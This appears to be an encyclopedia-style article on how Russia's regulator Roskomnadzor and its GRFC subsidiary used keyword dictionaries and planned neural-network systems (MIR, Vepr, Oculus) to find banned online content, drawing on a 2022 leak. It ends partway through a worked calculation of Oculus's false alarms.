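# Roskomnadzor's use of AI to monitor online content

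## The agency and its monitoring before neural networks (to 2021)

Roskomnadzor, the Federal Service for Supervision of Communications, Information Technology and Mass Media, is Russia's regulator of media, communications and the internet. Its duties include keeping the registers of web pages that Russian internet providers must block. Since about 2021 it has commissioned machine-learning systems to search text, images and video for "prohibited information", which is content that Russian law bans from distribution. The best known is Oculus, an image and video system that officials announced in February 2023. Before these projects, people searched for such content using lists of keywords, and they still did most of the searching in 2022.

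### The regulator and its radio centre

Roskomnadzor dates from 2008 and is subordinate to the Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media (Mintsifry). In Russia, a ministry drafts policy and rules, and a federal service beneath it enforces them. Andrey Lipov heads the service. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *В Роскомнадзоре предложили создать фонд развития ИКТ-инфраструктуры* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 he proposed that digital platforms pay into a fund for communications infrastructure.

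A misleadingly named subsidiary, the Main Radio Frequency Centre (GRFC), does most of the monitoring. It began in 2000 as a unit of an earlier communications regulator, passed to Roskomnadzor in 2008 and started monitoring compliance in May 2014, according to Meduza's *A ‘Wild Boar’ trained by Yandex* (2023), which draws on internal GRFC files that Belarusian hackers leaked in 2022. The centre had about 5,000 workers in eight branches and a 2022 budget of 20.5 billion rubles, roughly $280 million. These figures cover all its work, which includes more than looking for banned posts. For instance, it runs a free legal-aid service for citizens, set up in September 2021 on Roskomnadzor's initiative and described in the GRFC's *Публичный отчет о деятельности за I полугодие 2025 года*, a public report on the first half of 2025. Ruslan Nesterenko was the GRFC's interim head in July 2022.

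### What the law bans and who decides

The legal basis is Federal Law 149-FZ of 27 July 2006, "On Information, Information Technologies and Protection of Information", to which later amendments added the blocking powers. *A market of black boxes* (Ermoshina, Loveluck and Musiani, 2021), a study of Russian internet providers, dates the first central blacklist to 2012, after the protests over the 2011–2012 elections. By March 2014 there were four official lists: one for "extremist" sites, one for child pornography, suicide and drugs, one for copyright infringements, and one for calls to join unapproved rallies.

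Roskomnadzor is one of several bodies that can declare content illegal. Ermoshina and colleagues count at least eight, including the Prosecutor General's Office, the Interior Ministry, the tax service, the consumer-protection agency and various courts. Roskomnadzor therefore often carries out other bodies' decisions, and its monitoring gives them material to decide on.

For political content the body that matters most is the Prosecutor General's Office. Under the procedure in Roskomnadzor's *The Unified Register of Information*, which covers Articles 15.3, 15.3-1 and 15.3-2 of the law, a telecom operator must restrict access immediately once a request reaches it. The older entries on that register's list of grounds include calls for riots, for extremist activity and for unauthorised public events, as well as false reports that endanger life or public order. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine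 in February 2022 brought new ones:

- false information about the use of the Russian armed forces, or material that discredits them;
- calls for sanctions against Russia, its citizens or its companies;
- proposals to finance the enemy in an armed conflict, and information on how to do so.

According to DFRLab's *Russia takes next step in domestic internet surveillance* (2023), a 2022 law allows up to fifteen years in prison for spreading "fakes" about Russian troops, and in October 2022 lawmakers voted to extend the ban on "gay propaganda" to audiences of all ages. *Russia*, a country report by the US-based rights organisation Freedom House, adds that the Supreme Court named the "international LGBT movement" extremist in November 2023, and that a ban on publishing information about VPNs and other tools for getting round blocks took effect in March 2024.

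Few of these categories have clear boundaries. Victoria Arnold, who reports for the religious-freedom news service Forum 18, found blocked pages that opposed the war on religious grounds or supported LGBT+ people in religious communities (*Internet censorship and freedom of religion or belief*). With every new ground for blocking, the people who do the searching have to look for new words and make a new judgement about each result.

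### From a keyword to a block

*Inside the Censorship Machine*, an investigation by the Russian outlet IStories, gives the fullest account of the daily routine. IStories had access to the leaked files. The investigation describes the process in 2022, when staff had already worked this way for years.

The GRFC monitors news media with a program called AS MSMK, the automated system for monitoring means of mass communication. The program collects material published by outlets on a list supplied by Roskomnadzor and compares it with keyword dictionaries, which contain words and phrases for topics such as suicide, extremism or calls to protest. For example, if a regional news site publishes the time and place of an unauthorised protest and the article contains phrases from the protest dictionary, the program creates a "card", a record of a suspected violation, and adds it to that day's batch.

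An operator opens the card, reads the article and the readers' comments beneath it, and decides whether there is a violation. If not, the operator rejects the card and the matter ends. An accepted card goes automatically to the GRFC's examination department and then to Roskomnadzor. A call to an unauthorised protest falls under Article 15.3, so the Prosecutor General's Office issues the demand to restrict access, and telecom operators must then cut access at once. If the site deletes the article and reports this, the registry's staff check and tell telecom operators to restore access.

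Other material can take a slower route. According to Meduza, the card in the register first leads to a letter demanding removal, and Roskomnadzor blocks the page or the whole site only if the author does not comply. As a shortcut, staff also forward selected findings to prosecutors through ASKOV, a secure messenger that Roskomnadzor commissioned in 2019 for communication among law-enforcement bodies. By July 2022, ASKOV had close to 1,000 registered users, including people at the Interior Ministry, the National Guard and the President's Office.

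Enforcement of the blocks was automated early. Providers can download the register automatically, around the clock, and since December 2016 Roskomnadzor has used AS Revizor, a device or program on the provider's network, to check that they comply by testing whether banned pages still open. Ermoshina and colleagues found that some providers evaded these checks by filtering only the part of the network where Revizor was installed. Roskomnadzor has since become able to block sites without the providers' help, through state-controlled TSPU filtering equipment on their networks. Social networks also restrict material themselves. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, had blocked 94,942 videos, 1,569 community accounts and 787 personal accounts for users in Russia.

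Finding the material in the first place remained the slow part.

### What the machines searched and what people searched

Roskomnadzor had been trying to speed up the search since at least 2015. Global Voices' *Russian Censors Launch Automatic Online Media Monitoring System to Spot ‘Extremist’ Content* (2015) reported that the agency was testing an automatic scanner of online media in 19 regions that December. The scanner looked for offences under Article 4 of the mass media law: pornography, calls to violence or terrorism, extremist material and profanity. Aleksandr Zharov, then head of the agency, said the test version already found "twice as many" violations as before and would cover all of Russia before the end of 2016, according to Global Voices. The scanner did the job that AS MSMK does in the leaked files and may have been an early version of it. Zharov's claim is hard to assess because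 it doesn't include how many false alarms the scanner raised.

For social networks the GRFC had a separate program, AS MASM, the automated system for monitoring and analysing social media. It worked on the same principle, with an automatic search first and a human check afterwards, but it reached only part of the territory. In 2022, according to IStories, coverage looked like this:

| Searched automatically, then checked by a person | Searched by hand |
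|---|---|
| VKontakte | Instagram |
| Odnoklassniki | Facebook |
| Moi Mir | Twitter |
| Otvety.Mail.ru | TikTok |
| LiveJournal | Telegram |
| YouTube | Rutube |

Apart from YouTube, the services in the left-hand column are based in Russia. Most of the networks that people used to read uncensored news about the war are in the right-hand column. The division was not entirely strict, since *Inside Russia's internet monitoring* (Litavrin and Frenkel, 2023), an investigation of the same leak for the outlet Mediazona, describes a collection program that partially covered both YouTube and Telegram.

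Automatic monitoring of a platform did not cover every topic on it. In May 2020 Ivan Zuev, who ran the department that maintains the registers, wrote to colleagues that the GRFC's "efficiency with regard to social networks is low". Only the searches for child pornography and suicide content were then fully automated. Video monitoring was even less automated. Litavrin and Frenkel found that staff watched television series and broadcasts themselves to look for violations. From 2022 AS MSMK also received transcripts of radio and television, so speech could be searched by keyword.

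From about December 2021, the GRFC filled some of the gaps with Brand Analytics, a commercial media-monitoring product that companies normally use to track mentions of their brands. The GRFC's subscription allowed it to export up to five million items a month, and its staff used the product for daily reports on protest sentiment and criticism of President Putin. Brand Analytics, too, relied largely on keyword search, with added statistics on tone and audience.

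### How much one person could check

The leaked files include reports that new employees wrote at the end of their probation. In July 2022 one information analyst reported drawing up at least 100 cards a day on suspected violations and entering at least 40 by hand, while also looking for banned anime films. If the 40 came on top of the 100, she had under three and a half minutes for each in an eight-hour day. According to Meduza, other employees watched the main social networks and each logged 100 to 300 "fakes" about the war a day. When management asked for creative ideas to improve the work, one employee answered that the staff did not have "even a free finger".

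The better-known figures date from February 2023, when the GRFC announced Oculus and said that employees had been processing an average of 106 images and 101 videos a day by hand. Press reports disagree on whether this was the load of each employee or of the whole staff. TechRadar's *Russia launches AI monitoring tool Oculus to beef up its censorship machine* gives the figures per employee, while DFRLab gives a total of about 200 items for Roskomnadzor's staff. Meduza's *Russian authorities announce launch of Oculus* (2023) and The Moscow Times' *Russia Launches Web Crawler for Anti-Putin Memes, Banned Content* (2023) repeat the numbers without making clear which is meant.

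The figure of 207 items a day is more likely to be per person than for the whole centre. A single analyst handled well over 100 cards a day, so 207 items would be a strangely small output for an organisation of thousands. One worker could also manage that load, at just under five minutes per video, if most of the videos were short clips. However, Meduza's version describes the images and videos as "illegal", and if the GRFC counted only confirmed violations, 207 a day could be the centre's total. This affects any claim about how much labour Oculus saves, because on the more likely reading the GRFC was comparing one worker with an entire computer system.

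### Keywords, classifiers and two kinds of error

Keyword search caused much of the workload problem. The GRFC itself acknowledged that dictionary analysis was inaccurate and labour-intensive, since operators had to recheck so much by hand. A dictionary matches words regardless of context, so the name of a drug produces a card whether it appears in a dealer's advertisement, a court report or a doctor's warning. It also misses advertisements in which dealers use slang terms that aren't on the list.

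The GRFC turned instead to a classifier, a program that learns to sort material from examples. People first label thousands of texts as, say, "drug promotion" or "other". The program adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels as often as possible, then scores each new text by how closely it resembles the "drug promotion" examples. Staff choose the score above which a text goes to an operator. Unlike a plain list, a classifier can take account of the words around a drug's name, but it also learns any mistakes and prejudices in the labels.

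Two measures describe how well either method works. Precision is the share of flagged items that really belong to the category. Recall is the share of all items in the category that the system finds. Take 1,000 posts, of which 50 promote drugs. A dictionary flags 80 posts, and 40 of those are real cases:

- precision = 40 / 80 = 50%
- recall = 40 / 50 = 80%

Suppose someone then adds a common slang word to the dictionary. The dictionary now flags 150 posts, including 45 of the 50. Recall rises to 90%, but precision falls to 30%, and the operator has to read 70 more posts to find five more of the 50. Lowering a classifier's threshold has the same effect.

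An internal GRFC presentation published by IStories gives figures for how the dictionaries performed on social networks in January 2022. The GRFC labelled the figures "accuracy", but they are precision, the percentage of automatic finds that a person then confirmed. The last column is calculated from them by division.

| Topic | Dictionary finds confirmed by a person | Finds to read per real violation |
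|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 78% | 1.3 |
| Suicide | 50% | 2.0 |
| Hizb ut-Tahrir (a banned Islamist group) | 43% | 2.3 |
| Child pornography | 34% | 2.9 |
| Right Sector (a banned Ukrainian nationalist group) | 30% | 3.3 |
| Islamic State | 27% | 3.7 |

The weakest results are mostly for organisations, as one would expect, because news reports name Islamic State far more often than its supporters recruit for it. The table does not include war "fakes". According to Litavrin and Frenkel, the government treats all reports of killed civilians or destroyed social infrastructure as fake, so a program that only detects the subject comes close to what the censor wants, even though a word list cannot be used to determine whether a report is false.

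The presentation has no figures for recall, and the review process could not have produced any, because operators see only what the dictionary has flagged or what they find by hand. To learn how much the dictionary missed, the GRFC would have had to read a random sample of unflagged posts.

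## Plans for automated text analysis and forecasting (2021–2022)

Most of what is publicly known about the GRFC's plans for text analysis comes from a single hack. In November 2022 the Cyberpartisans, a Belarusian hacker group formed during the 2020 protests against Alexander Lukashenko, announced that they had copied more than two terabytes of the centre's files. In them, GRFC staff planned a set of neural networks that would search the Russian-language internet for prohibited information and forecast which topics might cause unrest, but only a small part of this worked by late 2022.

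### What the leak can prove

The GRFC confirmed the break-in but disputed the damage. It blamed a "previously unused vulnerability" and denied the hackers' claim to have encrypted staff workstations, according to *Cyber Partisans hack and disrupt Kremlin censor* (Cimpanu, 2022). It also said the hackers had not reached classified information or critical infrastructure. When the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) sent detailed questions about monitoring and censorship, the GRFC declined to answer and Roskomnadzor did not reply.

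Newsrooms gained access to the files in late December 2022, according to *The Largest Hack of Russian Censorship* (2023), by the Russian investigative outlet The Agency. Those that studied them included The Agency, IStories, Mediazona, The Insider, RFE/RL and the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. RFE/RL counts more than 700,000 letters and 2 million internal documents, while Litavrin and Frenkel report 1.2 terabytes, with about 1.5 million emails and 200,000 documents, mostly from 2020 to 2022. The newsrooms may have received different portions of the archive or counted in different ways. The hackers later posted 335 gigabytes online and shared the data with the whistleblower site Distributed Denial of Secrets, according to Cyber Security Connect, so outsiders could check at least part of it.

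The archive is very probably genuine. The GRFC's own admission supports this, as does a report, relayed in *Roskomnadzor’s structure was fined for improperly divulging employee information* (Dissent, 2023), that a Russian justice of the peace had fined the centre for leaking its employees' data. Someone could still have altered a single file, but several newsrooms examined the material separately, and their accounts of the main projects largely agree.

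Even genuine documents can be inaccurate. The emails and contracts are good evidence of what the staff wanted, whom they asked and what they paid. Presentations are weaker evidence because they were often meant to win approval or money. The archive ends in 2022, so it doesn't show what the GRFC built afterwards.

### From the crawler to the forecast

In 2020 the GRFC began work on a project called Clean Internet, which would replace an older automatic search that relied on keyword dictionaries. Its slides promised coverage of 100% of the Russian-language internet, apart from streaming services, which would get their own system. In outline, IStories found, the plan had three steps:

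1. A crawler, a program that automatically collects material from the internet, uploads text, audio, images and video from social networks, news media and search results.
2. Neural networks in the Unified Analysis Module check the material for prohibited information. MIR covers text, and Oculus covers images and video.
3. The results feed analysis and forecasts, which are Vepr's job.

Collecting content was the main obstacle. For websites, the GRFC depended on Yandex, Russia's largest search engine, whose search interface lets programs send queries and receive results directly. For social networks, it used a crawler from a small company, Vector IKS, and planned to extend it to Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, TikTok, Rutube and the blogging platform Yandex.Dzen in 2023.

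A crawler can't read a closed group without an account that the group's administrator has let in. The GRFC therefore planned a "bot farm", a program to create and run fake accounts, for May 2023. According to The Agency, each account had to last at least three months in public communities and one month in closed ones. Sources disagree about the bot farm's purpose. DFRLab's *Data leak suggests crackdown on anti-war social media posts* (2023) describes a tool for amplifying official media, whereas Litavrin and Frenkel write that the accounts were for reading messages, not posting. The requirement that accounts last in closed groups fits the second description better. But The Agency also found that the stated aims included promptly publishing posts and comments, so the GRFC may have wanted the bot farm for both purposes.

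### MIR: finding prohibited text

MIR, the information system for monitoring internet resources, would sort texts into legal and illegal. Its developers also wanted it to recognise the names of people, places and organisations and to judge whether a text mentioned them positively, negatively or neutrally. It would group messages by topic and news story, and compare texts to find reprints and "mirrors", which are copies of blocked sites at new addresses. It would also trace a publication from its original source, predict its spread and traffic, and estimate the gender, age, education and income of its readers.

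Detecting mirrors of blocked pages is easier than detecting "opinion manipulation" and the encouragement of polarised opinions, which the developers also wanted MIR to do. A mirror carries much the same text as the blocked page, so anyone can check whether the program was right. For the other two tasks, the only standard of correctness is the judgement of whoever labels the examples.

By 2023, the neural networks were meant to recognise calls for the violent overthrow of the government, insults to the president, "fakes" about the president and the state, and "propaganda" of non-traditional sexual relations. IStories found no sign in the files that the networks could already do so. The Unified Analysis Module was finding material on drugs, suicide, child pornography and two banned organisations in Yandex search results. None of MIR's wider functions, such as searching for mirror sites, was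 in place.

Litavrin and Frenkel, however, write that the agency was already using most of the technology, including for posts about the war. On 25 February 2022, a day after the full-scale invasion began, Clean Internet was assigned to search for calls to illegal rallies over Ukraine. The two accounts are compatible if that search ran on keywords. In 2022 the GRFC merged AS MASM, its keyword program for social networks, with Clean Internet, so a Clean Internet search did not necessarily use a neural network.

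### Vepr: forecasting trouble

Vepr, Russian for "wild boar", was the more ambitious project. It was meant to look for "points of information tension", a term the files define in more than one way. IStories describes such a point as the spread of publications that can cause a reaction in society. Meduza defines it more narrowly as socially significant information that is spread "in the guise of true facts" and endangers public safety. Under the narrower definition, Vepr would look for dangerous falsehoods, but the broader one would also cover true reports if enough people reacted to them.

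The list of 101 topics for Vepr fits the broader definition. Some entries concern serious crime or security, such as child pornography, school shootings, phishing sites and leaks of personal data. Many others are ordinary politics:

- killings of civilians, losses of troops and equipment, and President Putin's "critical" state of health, all under the heading of false information about the war;
- criticism of Russian education, healthcare and the standard of living;
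- "antimilitarism", separatism and "imposing tolerance";
- opposition sentiment, with separate entries for Moscow, Crimea and each federal district;
- discussion of the BRICS group of countries, the "cowardice of modern Cossacks", and any mention of Roskomnadzor itself.

GRFC employees already wrote semi-manual reports on many of these topics, and several of the odder ones, including BRICS and the Cossacks, match searches they ran in the commercial product Brand Analytics. The list therefore looks more like an inventory of existing work than a new theory of unrest, and the agency wanted to hand most of that work over to Vepr.

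The Agency describes how Vepr would work. If, for example, a post about a hospital closure started to spread in one region, the system would look for the original source, estimate the audience's size and draw a "tension graph" that rises or falls with the discussion. It would show the operator which accounts were driving the discussion and whether any participants were breaking the law. It would then forecast how the discussion would develop and assess whether it could become a threat to "information security". Finally, the GRFC would pass the data to the authorities.

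The planners cared most about the people who spread information. They wanted to build psychological portraits of these people from social networks and to check whether a media outlet's funding made it a "foreign agent". They wrote that preventive work should target distributors rather than readers, citing perestroika, when, in their view, "sleeping" points of tension grew quickly once someone promoted them.

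IStories also considers it significant that the developers were required to agree on a "threat and violator model" with the Federal Security Service (FSB) and the export-control service. It interprets this as a list of whom Vepr protects and who threatens them. But Russian state IT projects routinely use the same term for a document on who might attack the computer system itself, so the requirement alone is poor evidence of political targeting, much weaker than the topic list.

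### The January 2022 test

The internal presentation with the dictionaries' results for January 2022 also has figures for the Unified Analysis Module. The percentages are again the share of automatic finds that a person confirmed, and the last column is calculated from the module's figures by division.

| Topic | Neural module | Dictionaries | Module finds to read per real violation |
|---|---|---|---|
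| Drugs | 72% | 78% | 1.4 |
| Suicide | 60% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Child pornography | 79% | 34% | 1.3 |
| Islamic State | 14% | 27% | 7.1 |
| Right Sector | 20% | 30% | 5.0 |

The module has a large advantage for child pornography, where an operator would reject 21 of every 100 flagged items instead of 66. It performs poorly for Islamic State content, where an operator would reject 86 of every 100 and, at three minutes an item, spend more than four hours on those alone.

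These figures again measure only precision, and recall could reverse the ranking. If there were 100 real Islamic State posts, a dictionary that flagged 100 texts and was right about 27 would have a precision of 27% and find 27% of the posts. A neural network that flagged 500 texts and was right about 70 would have a precision of only 14% but find 70% of the posts. The operator would prefer the dictionary, while a censor who wants to miss as little as possible would prefer the network. The GRFC's figures are not enough to tell whether anything like this happened.

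The comparison may also be unfair to either method. The dictionaries were used on social networks, while the module seems to have been used on Yandex search results, and precision depends heavily on how common violations are in the material. For example, a program might catch 80% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of other texts. If 200 of 1,000 texts are violations, it flags 160 real cases and 40 false ones, a precision of 80%. If only 20 are violations, it flags 16 real cases and 49 false ones, and its precision drops to 25%. A fair test would have run both methods on the same texts and stated how many there were.

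The GRFC expected a combined system to reach 65% or more by December 2022. This target appears beside child pornography in the published table, but the module had already exceeded it on that topic, so it probably applies to all the topics together. Flagging a text only when both the module and the dictionary flag it can raise precision, but it misses every case that only one of them catches.

### Labels, researchers and contractors

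From autumn 2021 to February 2022, the GRFC used Toloka, a Yandex platform where people label data for payment, to prepare suicide-related training examples for the module. Litavrin and Frenkel could not establish whether the tasks were limited to the agency's own employees. Yandex told them that it had never enabled such a mode specifically for Roskomnadzor. The GRFC's monitoring staff did not label political examples, such as calls for "riots", until the summer of 2022, which helps to explain why the January test had no such category. This labelling added work for a department that was already short of time.

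Yandex's larger contribution was access to search. In May 2020 the GRFC could send 1,000 queries a day and asked for more. Yandex declined to extend access for free, and the GRFC considered other search engines but rejected them. In December 2020 it asked for 300,000 queries a day and, according to its own reports, got them in 2021. Litavrin and Frenkel's chronology shows that Yandex refused the first request but later agreed to a higher limit. The Bell's less detailed *A regulator leak helps us understand how censorship works* states that Yandex refused.

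Yandex denies giving the agency preferential treatment but doesn't dispute that the GRFC used the search interface. A 300-fold increase would be preferential only if other customers couldn't get the same terms. Yandex also told RFE/RL that it took no part in GRFC projects for "searching or removing links" and had received no lists of links. This conflicts with RFE/RL's reading of spreadsheets titled "Special Task Yandex U", in which GRFC staff collected links to material about the war for deletion.

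The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology did the scientific groundwork for Vepr under a 10-million-ruble contract. Konstantin Vorontsov, who headed the institute's department of machine learning and digital humanities, led the team. The researchers studied China's censorship, which they considered the most complex in the world, and produced a document of about 500 pages. Litavrin and Frenkel call it poorly structured. Its list of possible threats ranges from terrorism and draft evasion to collecting one's own trimmed nails. A classifier can't learn much from categories this loose. The contract to build Vepr went to the St Petersburg company NeoBIT.

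The work on MIR went to Vector IKS, which had two employees, according to a Russian company database, but 2021 revenue of 50 million rubles. To cover the networks that staff still searched by hand, the GRFC also planned a contract with Kribrum, a social-media monitoring company owned by Natalia Kaspersky and Igor Ashmanov. Kribrum offered its system for 21 million rubles a year. It claimed to process 447 million accounts a day, including their likes, subscriptions and group memberships, and to identify each account's risk of taking part in "riots". GRFC staff had already used Brand Analytics to make several thousand summary reports.

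### Too few specialists, and an expert's doubts

The GRFC struggled to find people to build its planned systems. In October 2020 an employee suggested approaching neural-network experts on a friendly, unpaid basis. Ivan Zuev, who ran the registers department, expected a rude refusal because there was no budget, the technical problems were dull and IT people disliked Roskomnadzor. His deputy, Alexander Mitkin, proposed offering them introductions to powerful people, a mention in reports to the head of the agency and "our friendship". Denis Kasimov, head of digital transformation, later wrote that the experts who could do the work were busy with government requests connected to the invasion of Ukraine, and that sanctions made deadlines hard to predict.

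AI monitoring projects can fail even with funding and official backing. IStories' *AI at the (Federal Security) Service* (2026) reports that work on an AI news-monitoring system for the FSB stopped in 2025 because, according to a source familiar with the project, the contractor could not deliver it.

An anonymous machine-learning specialist who sat on the GRFC's expert council told IStories that automated censorship on this scale was possible in theory but absurdly expensive. He said it would need teams to collect and label data and engineer the system, and a data centre with modern graphics cards, whereas a few hundred poorly paid moderators could do the job by hand. He called the project "a great excuse to steal from the budget". His cost argument was reasonable in early 2023 but would weaken as computing and ready-made models became cheaper.

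His objection to Vepr was different. He said companies would pay millions for slightly better predictions of which online advertisements work, but even those predictions are difficult, so a forecast of politics from social-media posts would be less reliable than flipping a coin. This is one person's opinion, not a test result, and it concerns forecasting, while much of Vepr's planned work was simpler. A program can count posts and show that a topic is growing without being able to predict a protest. Even forecasts more accurate than a coin flip could be useless, because large protests are rare and a program that always predicted "no protest" would usually be right. To test the forecasts, Vepr's developers would have had to record its warnings in advance and compare them with what happened. The published accounts of the leak mention no such trial.

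The outlets also disagree about when Vepr was due. IStories gives the end of 2024 and Meduza gives July 2023, while The Agency found no launch date in its documents. *Russia preparing new Vepr surveillance system* (Cimpanu, 2023), which draws on the Russian news agency TASS and the newspaper Vedomosti, reported in February 2023 that the GRFC was testing Vepr and planned to introduce it in the second half of the year. Officials told Vedomosti that it would monitor and predict tension but not remove content. None of these accounts confirms that Vepr or the full version of MIR entered regular service. In 2024, Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia's General Radio Frequency Center Leads Moscow's Internet Crackdown* still described the GRFC's neural networks for social media as under development, but it relied on an article from February 2023.

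## Oculus, the image and video system (2021–2025)

Of MIR, Vepr and Oculus, only Oculus has had a public launch. The GRFC commissioned a study in 2021, ordered the system in August 2022 and announced on 13 February 2023 that it was working. The leaked specification shows what the agency wanted Oculus to find, but there is much less evidence of what it can do.

### From a study to a launch

In 2021 the GRFC paid 14.01 million rubles before tax for research into whether AI could find violations in images and video, according to its annual report for that year. The researchers compared recognition algorithms, chose the most suitable and built a software mock-up to show that they worked. The report doesn't name the researchers, but they were probably from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, since IStories attributes the Oculus study to a laboratory there led by Dmitry Velichkin. The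 GRFC refused another AI study it had ordered that year, on analysing the "information space", because the results did not fully meet the specification.

The GRFC also completed two related tools in 2021. Argus was a prototype for detecting child pornography in photographs, and MARS was a service staff could use to collect and label images and text for training neural networks.

In February 2022 Alexander Fedotov, head of the GRFC's science and technology centre, and Roman Korostashov, head of its analysis department, demonstrated a mock-up of Oculus. They said it recognised cuts on wrists, banned symbols, people riding on the outside of trains and a masked person. They showed no results for protests, although internal presentations on Oculus described recognising protest activity as its main goal. Selected examples like these can't show how often a program fails.

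Sources disagree about the date of the development contract. Meduza's report on the launch, based on the Interfax news agency, dates the 57.7-million-ruble tender to September 2021. Meduza's *Roskomnadzor sets aside 58 million rubles for system to find banned content*, based on the newspaper Kommersant, gives the same sum but a deadline of 12 December 2022, then four months away, which implies August 2022. IStories and DFRLab also give August 2022, and that date is almost certainly right, because the GRFC was still adding items to the specification in February 2022. The September date may belong to the 2021 research contract, though the annual report doesn't give the month.

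The contract went to Eksikyushn RDC, a Moscow company whose name is a Russian spelling of "Execution". GRFC employees spent the summer of 2022 labelling training images, even during their holidays. In September one of them sent a colleague a folder of examples that included doctored pictures of President Putin, and reminded the colleague that Oculus should track pictures of all members of the government.

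The GRFC says it tested Oculus in December 2022 and connected it to its other monitoring tools in January 2023. When the GRFC announced the launch, its representative told the newspaper Vedomosti that the system was already working at full scale, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia's media watchdog launches search system of banned content Oculus*. The hacked files end too early to confirm this. In the GRFC's design, a separate crawler collects the material and Oculus only analyses it, although The Moscow Times calls Oculus a web crawler.

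### The list of violations

Annex 1 to the Oculus specification, which was among the leaked files, sets out eight categories of "priority" violations:

| Category | Examples in the annex |
|---|---|
| Extremism and terrorism | Executions; flags, slogans and leaders' names of banned groups; justifying the violent overthrow of the government; accusing the president of extremism |
| Calls for illegal mass events and riots | Protest posters; indirect calls with a hidden meaning; approval of the actions described |
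| Insulting the president | Doctored photos, caricatures and sexual images; obscene language; comparisons with Hitler, a werewolf, a dictator or a traitor |
| Suicide | Methods; calls to suicide; searches for a partner; suicide "games" |
| Drugs | Places to buy them; job offers in the trade; production, cultivation and use |
| Drawing minors into dangerous or illegal acts | School shootings, arranged fights, train surfing, climbing on roofs, choking games, bullying, eating disorders |
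| "Propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations" | Attractive portrayals of LGBT people; flags; parades; "masculine female faces" and men wearing make-up |
| Tobacco | Smoking in films and programmes, unless it is essential to the artistic intention |

Many of these items concern real danger to life, and some platforms outside Russia also remove suicide instructions or terrorist recruitment videos. Other items concern opinions or a person's appearance. The category on mass events is especially loose, because one of its signs is that the author expresses a negative attitude to a situation. The annex doesn't make clear whether this sign is enough by itself or must appear with a call to action. If it is enough, a poster that only expresses a complaint would count.

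According to IStories, the GRFC added three of the political items on 17 February 2022, a week before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine: calls for or justification of the violent overthrow of the government, insults to the president, and accusations that he is an extremist. These additions were therefore not a reaction to posts about the invasion, though the date doesn't prove that anyone at the GRFC knew the war was coming.

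The public descriptions were vaguer than the annex but disclosed some of the political targets. The purposes reported in August 2022 included detecting calls for illegal gatherings, "gay propaganda" and "disrespect for the authorities". In the annex, the category for disrespect covers only the president. At the launch, the GRFC named extremism, illegal mass events, suicide, drugs and "LGBT propaganda", followed by "and other". It did not mention the president, caricatures of him or men wearing make-up, all of which were in the annex.

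The annex has no category for child pornography, perhaps because Argus already covered it, and none for false information about the war. But the GRFC mentioned both when it explained why it needed tools like Oculus. Since the annex lists only priorities, the developers may have added these subjects later.

### Symbols, scenes and text

A neural network receives an image as a grid of numbers that describe the colour of each pixel. It detects edges and simple shapes, combines them into larger patterns, and then gives the image a score for each category it has learned. Training and the choice of a threshold work as they do for text.

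Symbols are the easiest to detect. A banned group's flag looks much the same everywhere, so a network can learn to recognise it from a modest number of examples, even when it is folded or partly hidden. But, as with keywords, recognising the flag doesn't show whether the image is propaganda, a news photograph or a page from a history book.

Scenes and actions depend on how objects and people relate to each other. To recognise train surfing, the system must distinguish a teenager clinging to the outside of a carriage from a passenger standing beside it. Some items in the annex can't be identified from a picture alone. One is images of painfully thin people who refuse food, but a photograph doesn't show whether a thin person refuses food or has an illness. For "masculine female faces", the network can only reproduce the opinion of whoever labelled the training photographs.

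The system finds the letters in an image, converts them into ordinary text, and then checks that text for violations. The folder sent in September 2022 also contained a dictionary for recognising accusations of extremism against the president and support for overthrowing the authorities. This suggests that the check relied at least partly on word lists, which would bring back the false alarms that the GRFC was trying to avoid.

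DFRLab writes that Oculus would reportedly be able to identify people at mass gatherings even "under a beard or a mask" and determine their age. Finding a masked face in a picture is much easier than naming the person, which requires a collection of photographs of known people for comparison. The published accounts of Oculus do not describe such a collection, so it is unclear whether the system can name anyone.

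### Memes and moving pictures

The GRFC's own authors admitted that memes were difficult to monitor automatically because they often refer to other memes, so a system would need "a contextual understanding of internet culture", including recent events and political views. For example, Soviet television showed *Swan Lake* during the attempted coup of August 1991, and Russians have since used the ballet to joke about the fall of their leaders. A picture of four dancers with the caption "Soon on all channels" contains no banned symbol, insult or word that a keyword filter would catch, and a system that flagged every picture of ballet would be useless because it would flag too many harmless ones.

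The GRFC planned to finish its research on violations in memes in 2024. The problem has become easier because general-purpose models that process images and text together can now explain many memes. It is not publicly known whether Oculus uses such a model.

At the launch, the GRFC said Oculus would later learn to recognise drawn content and hard-to-read handwriting, among other things. The first version therefore probably could not reliably recognise caricatures of the president, although they had been in the annex for a year.

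Recognising actions in video can require comparing several frames, because a single frame of two boys with their arms around each other could come from a fight or a hug. The GRFC wanted Oculus to classify actions in video by 2024, including protests, self-harm, school shootings and fights, but IStories found no sign of progress in the files. According to the launch statement, Oculus recognises "unlawful scenes and activities". This is compatible with the later plans if the first version judged each image separately, since a still photograph is often enough to recognise an activity such as train surfing.

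### Two hundred thousand images a day

The GRFC said that Oculus would analyse more than 200,000 images a day at about three seconds per image. At that speed, a system handling one image at a time would finish only 28,800 a day, so Oculus would have to process about seven at once to reach 200,000.

Konstantin Bulanov, the GRFC's digital technologies director, said the system would need at least 48 servers with graphics accelerators to run stably. This is a lot of hardware for processing seven images at once. If the GRFC divided the work evenly, each server would receive one image about every 21 seconds. Bulanov may have been allowing for video, busy hours or several neural networks that check each image in turn.

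Video would use up the capacity quickly. If Oculus checked one frame per second, a one-minute clip would count as 60 images, and 200,000 images would cover only about 3,300 such clips.

The capacity is also small compared with the Russian-language internet. If one in a thousand of the 447 million accounts that Kribrum claimed to process each day posted one picture, that would make 447,000 pictures, more than twice what Oculus was meant to handle. The crawler must therefore select which images Oculus checks, and a prohibited image that it never collects will stay up however good the neural network is.

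### How many alarms would be false

Roskomnadzor has not published an accuracy figure for Oculus, and the GRFC's January 2022 test covered only text. The effects of different accuracy levels at this scale can still be calculated.

Assume that 1 image in 1,000 is prohibited, that Oculus finds 95% of the prohibited images and that it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Of 200,000 images, 200 are then prohibited and 199,800 are harmless:

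- true finds = 200 × 95% = 190
- false alarms = 199,800 × 1% = 1,998
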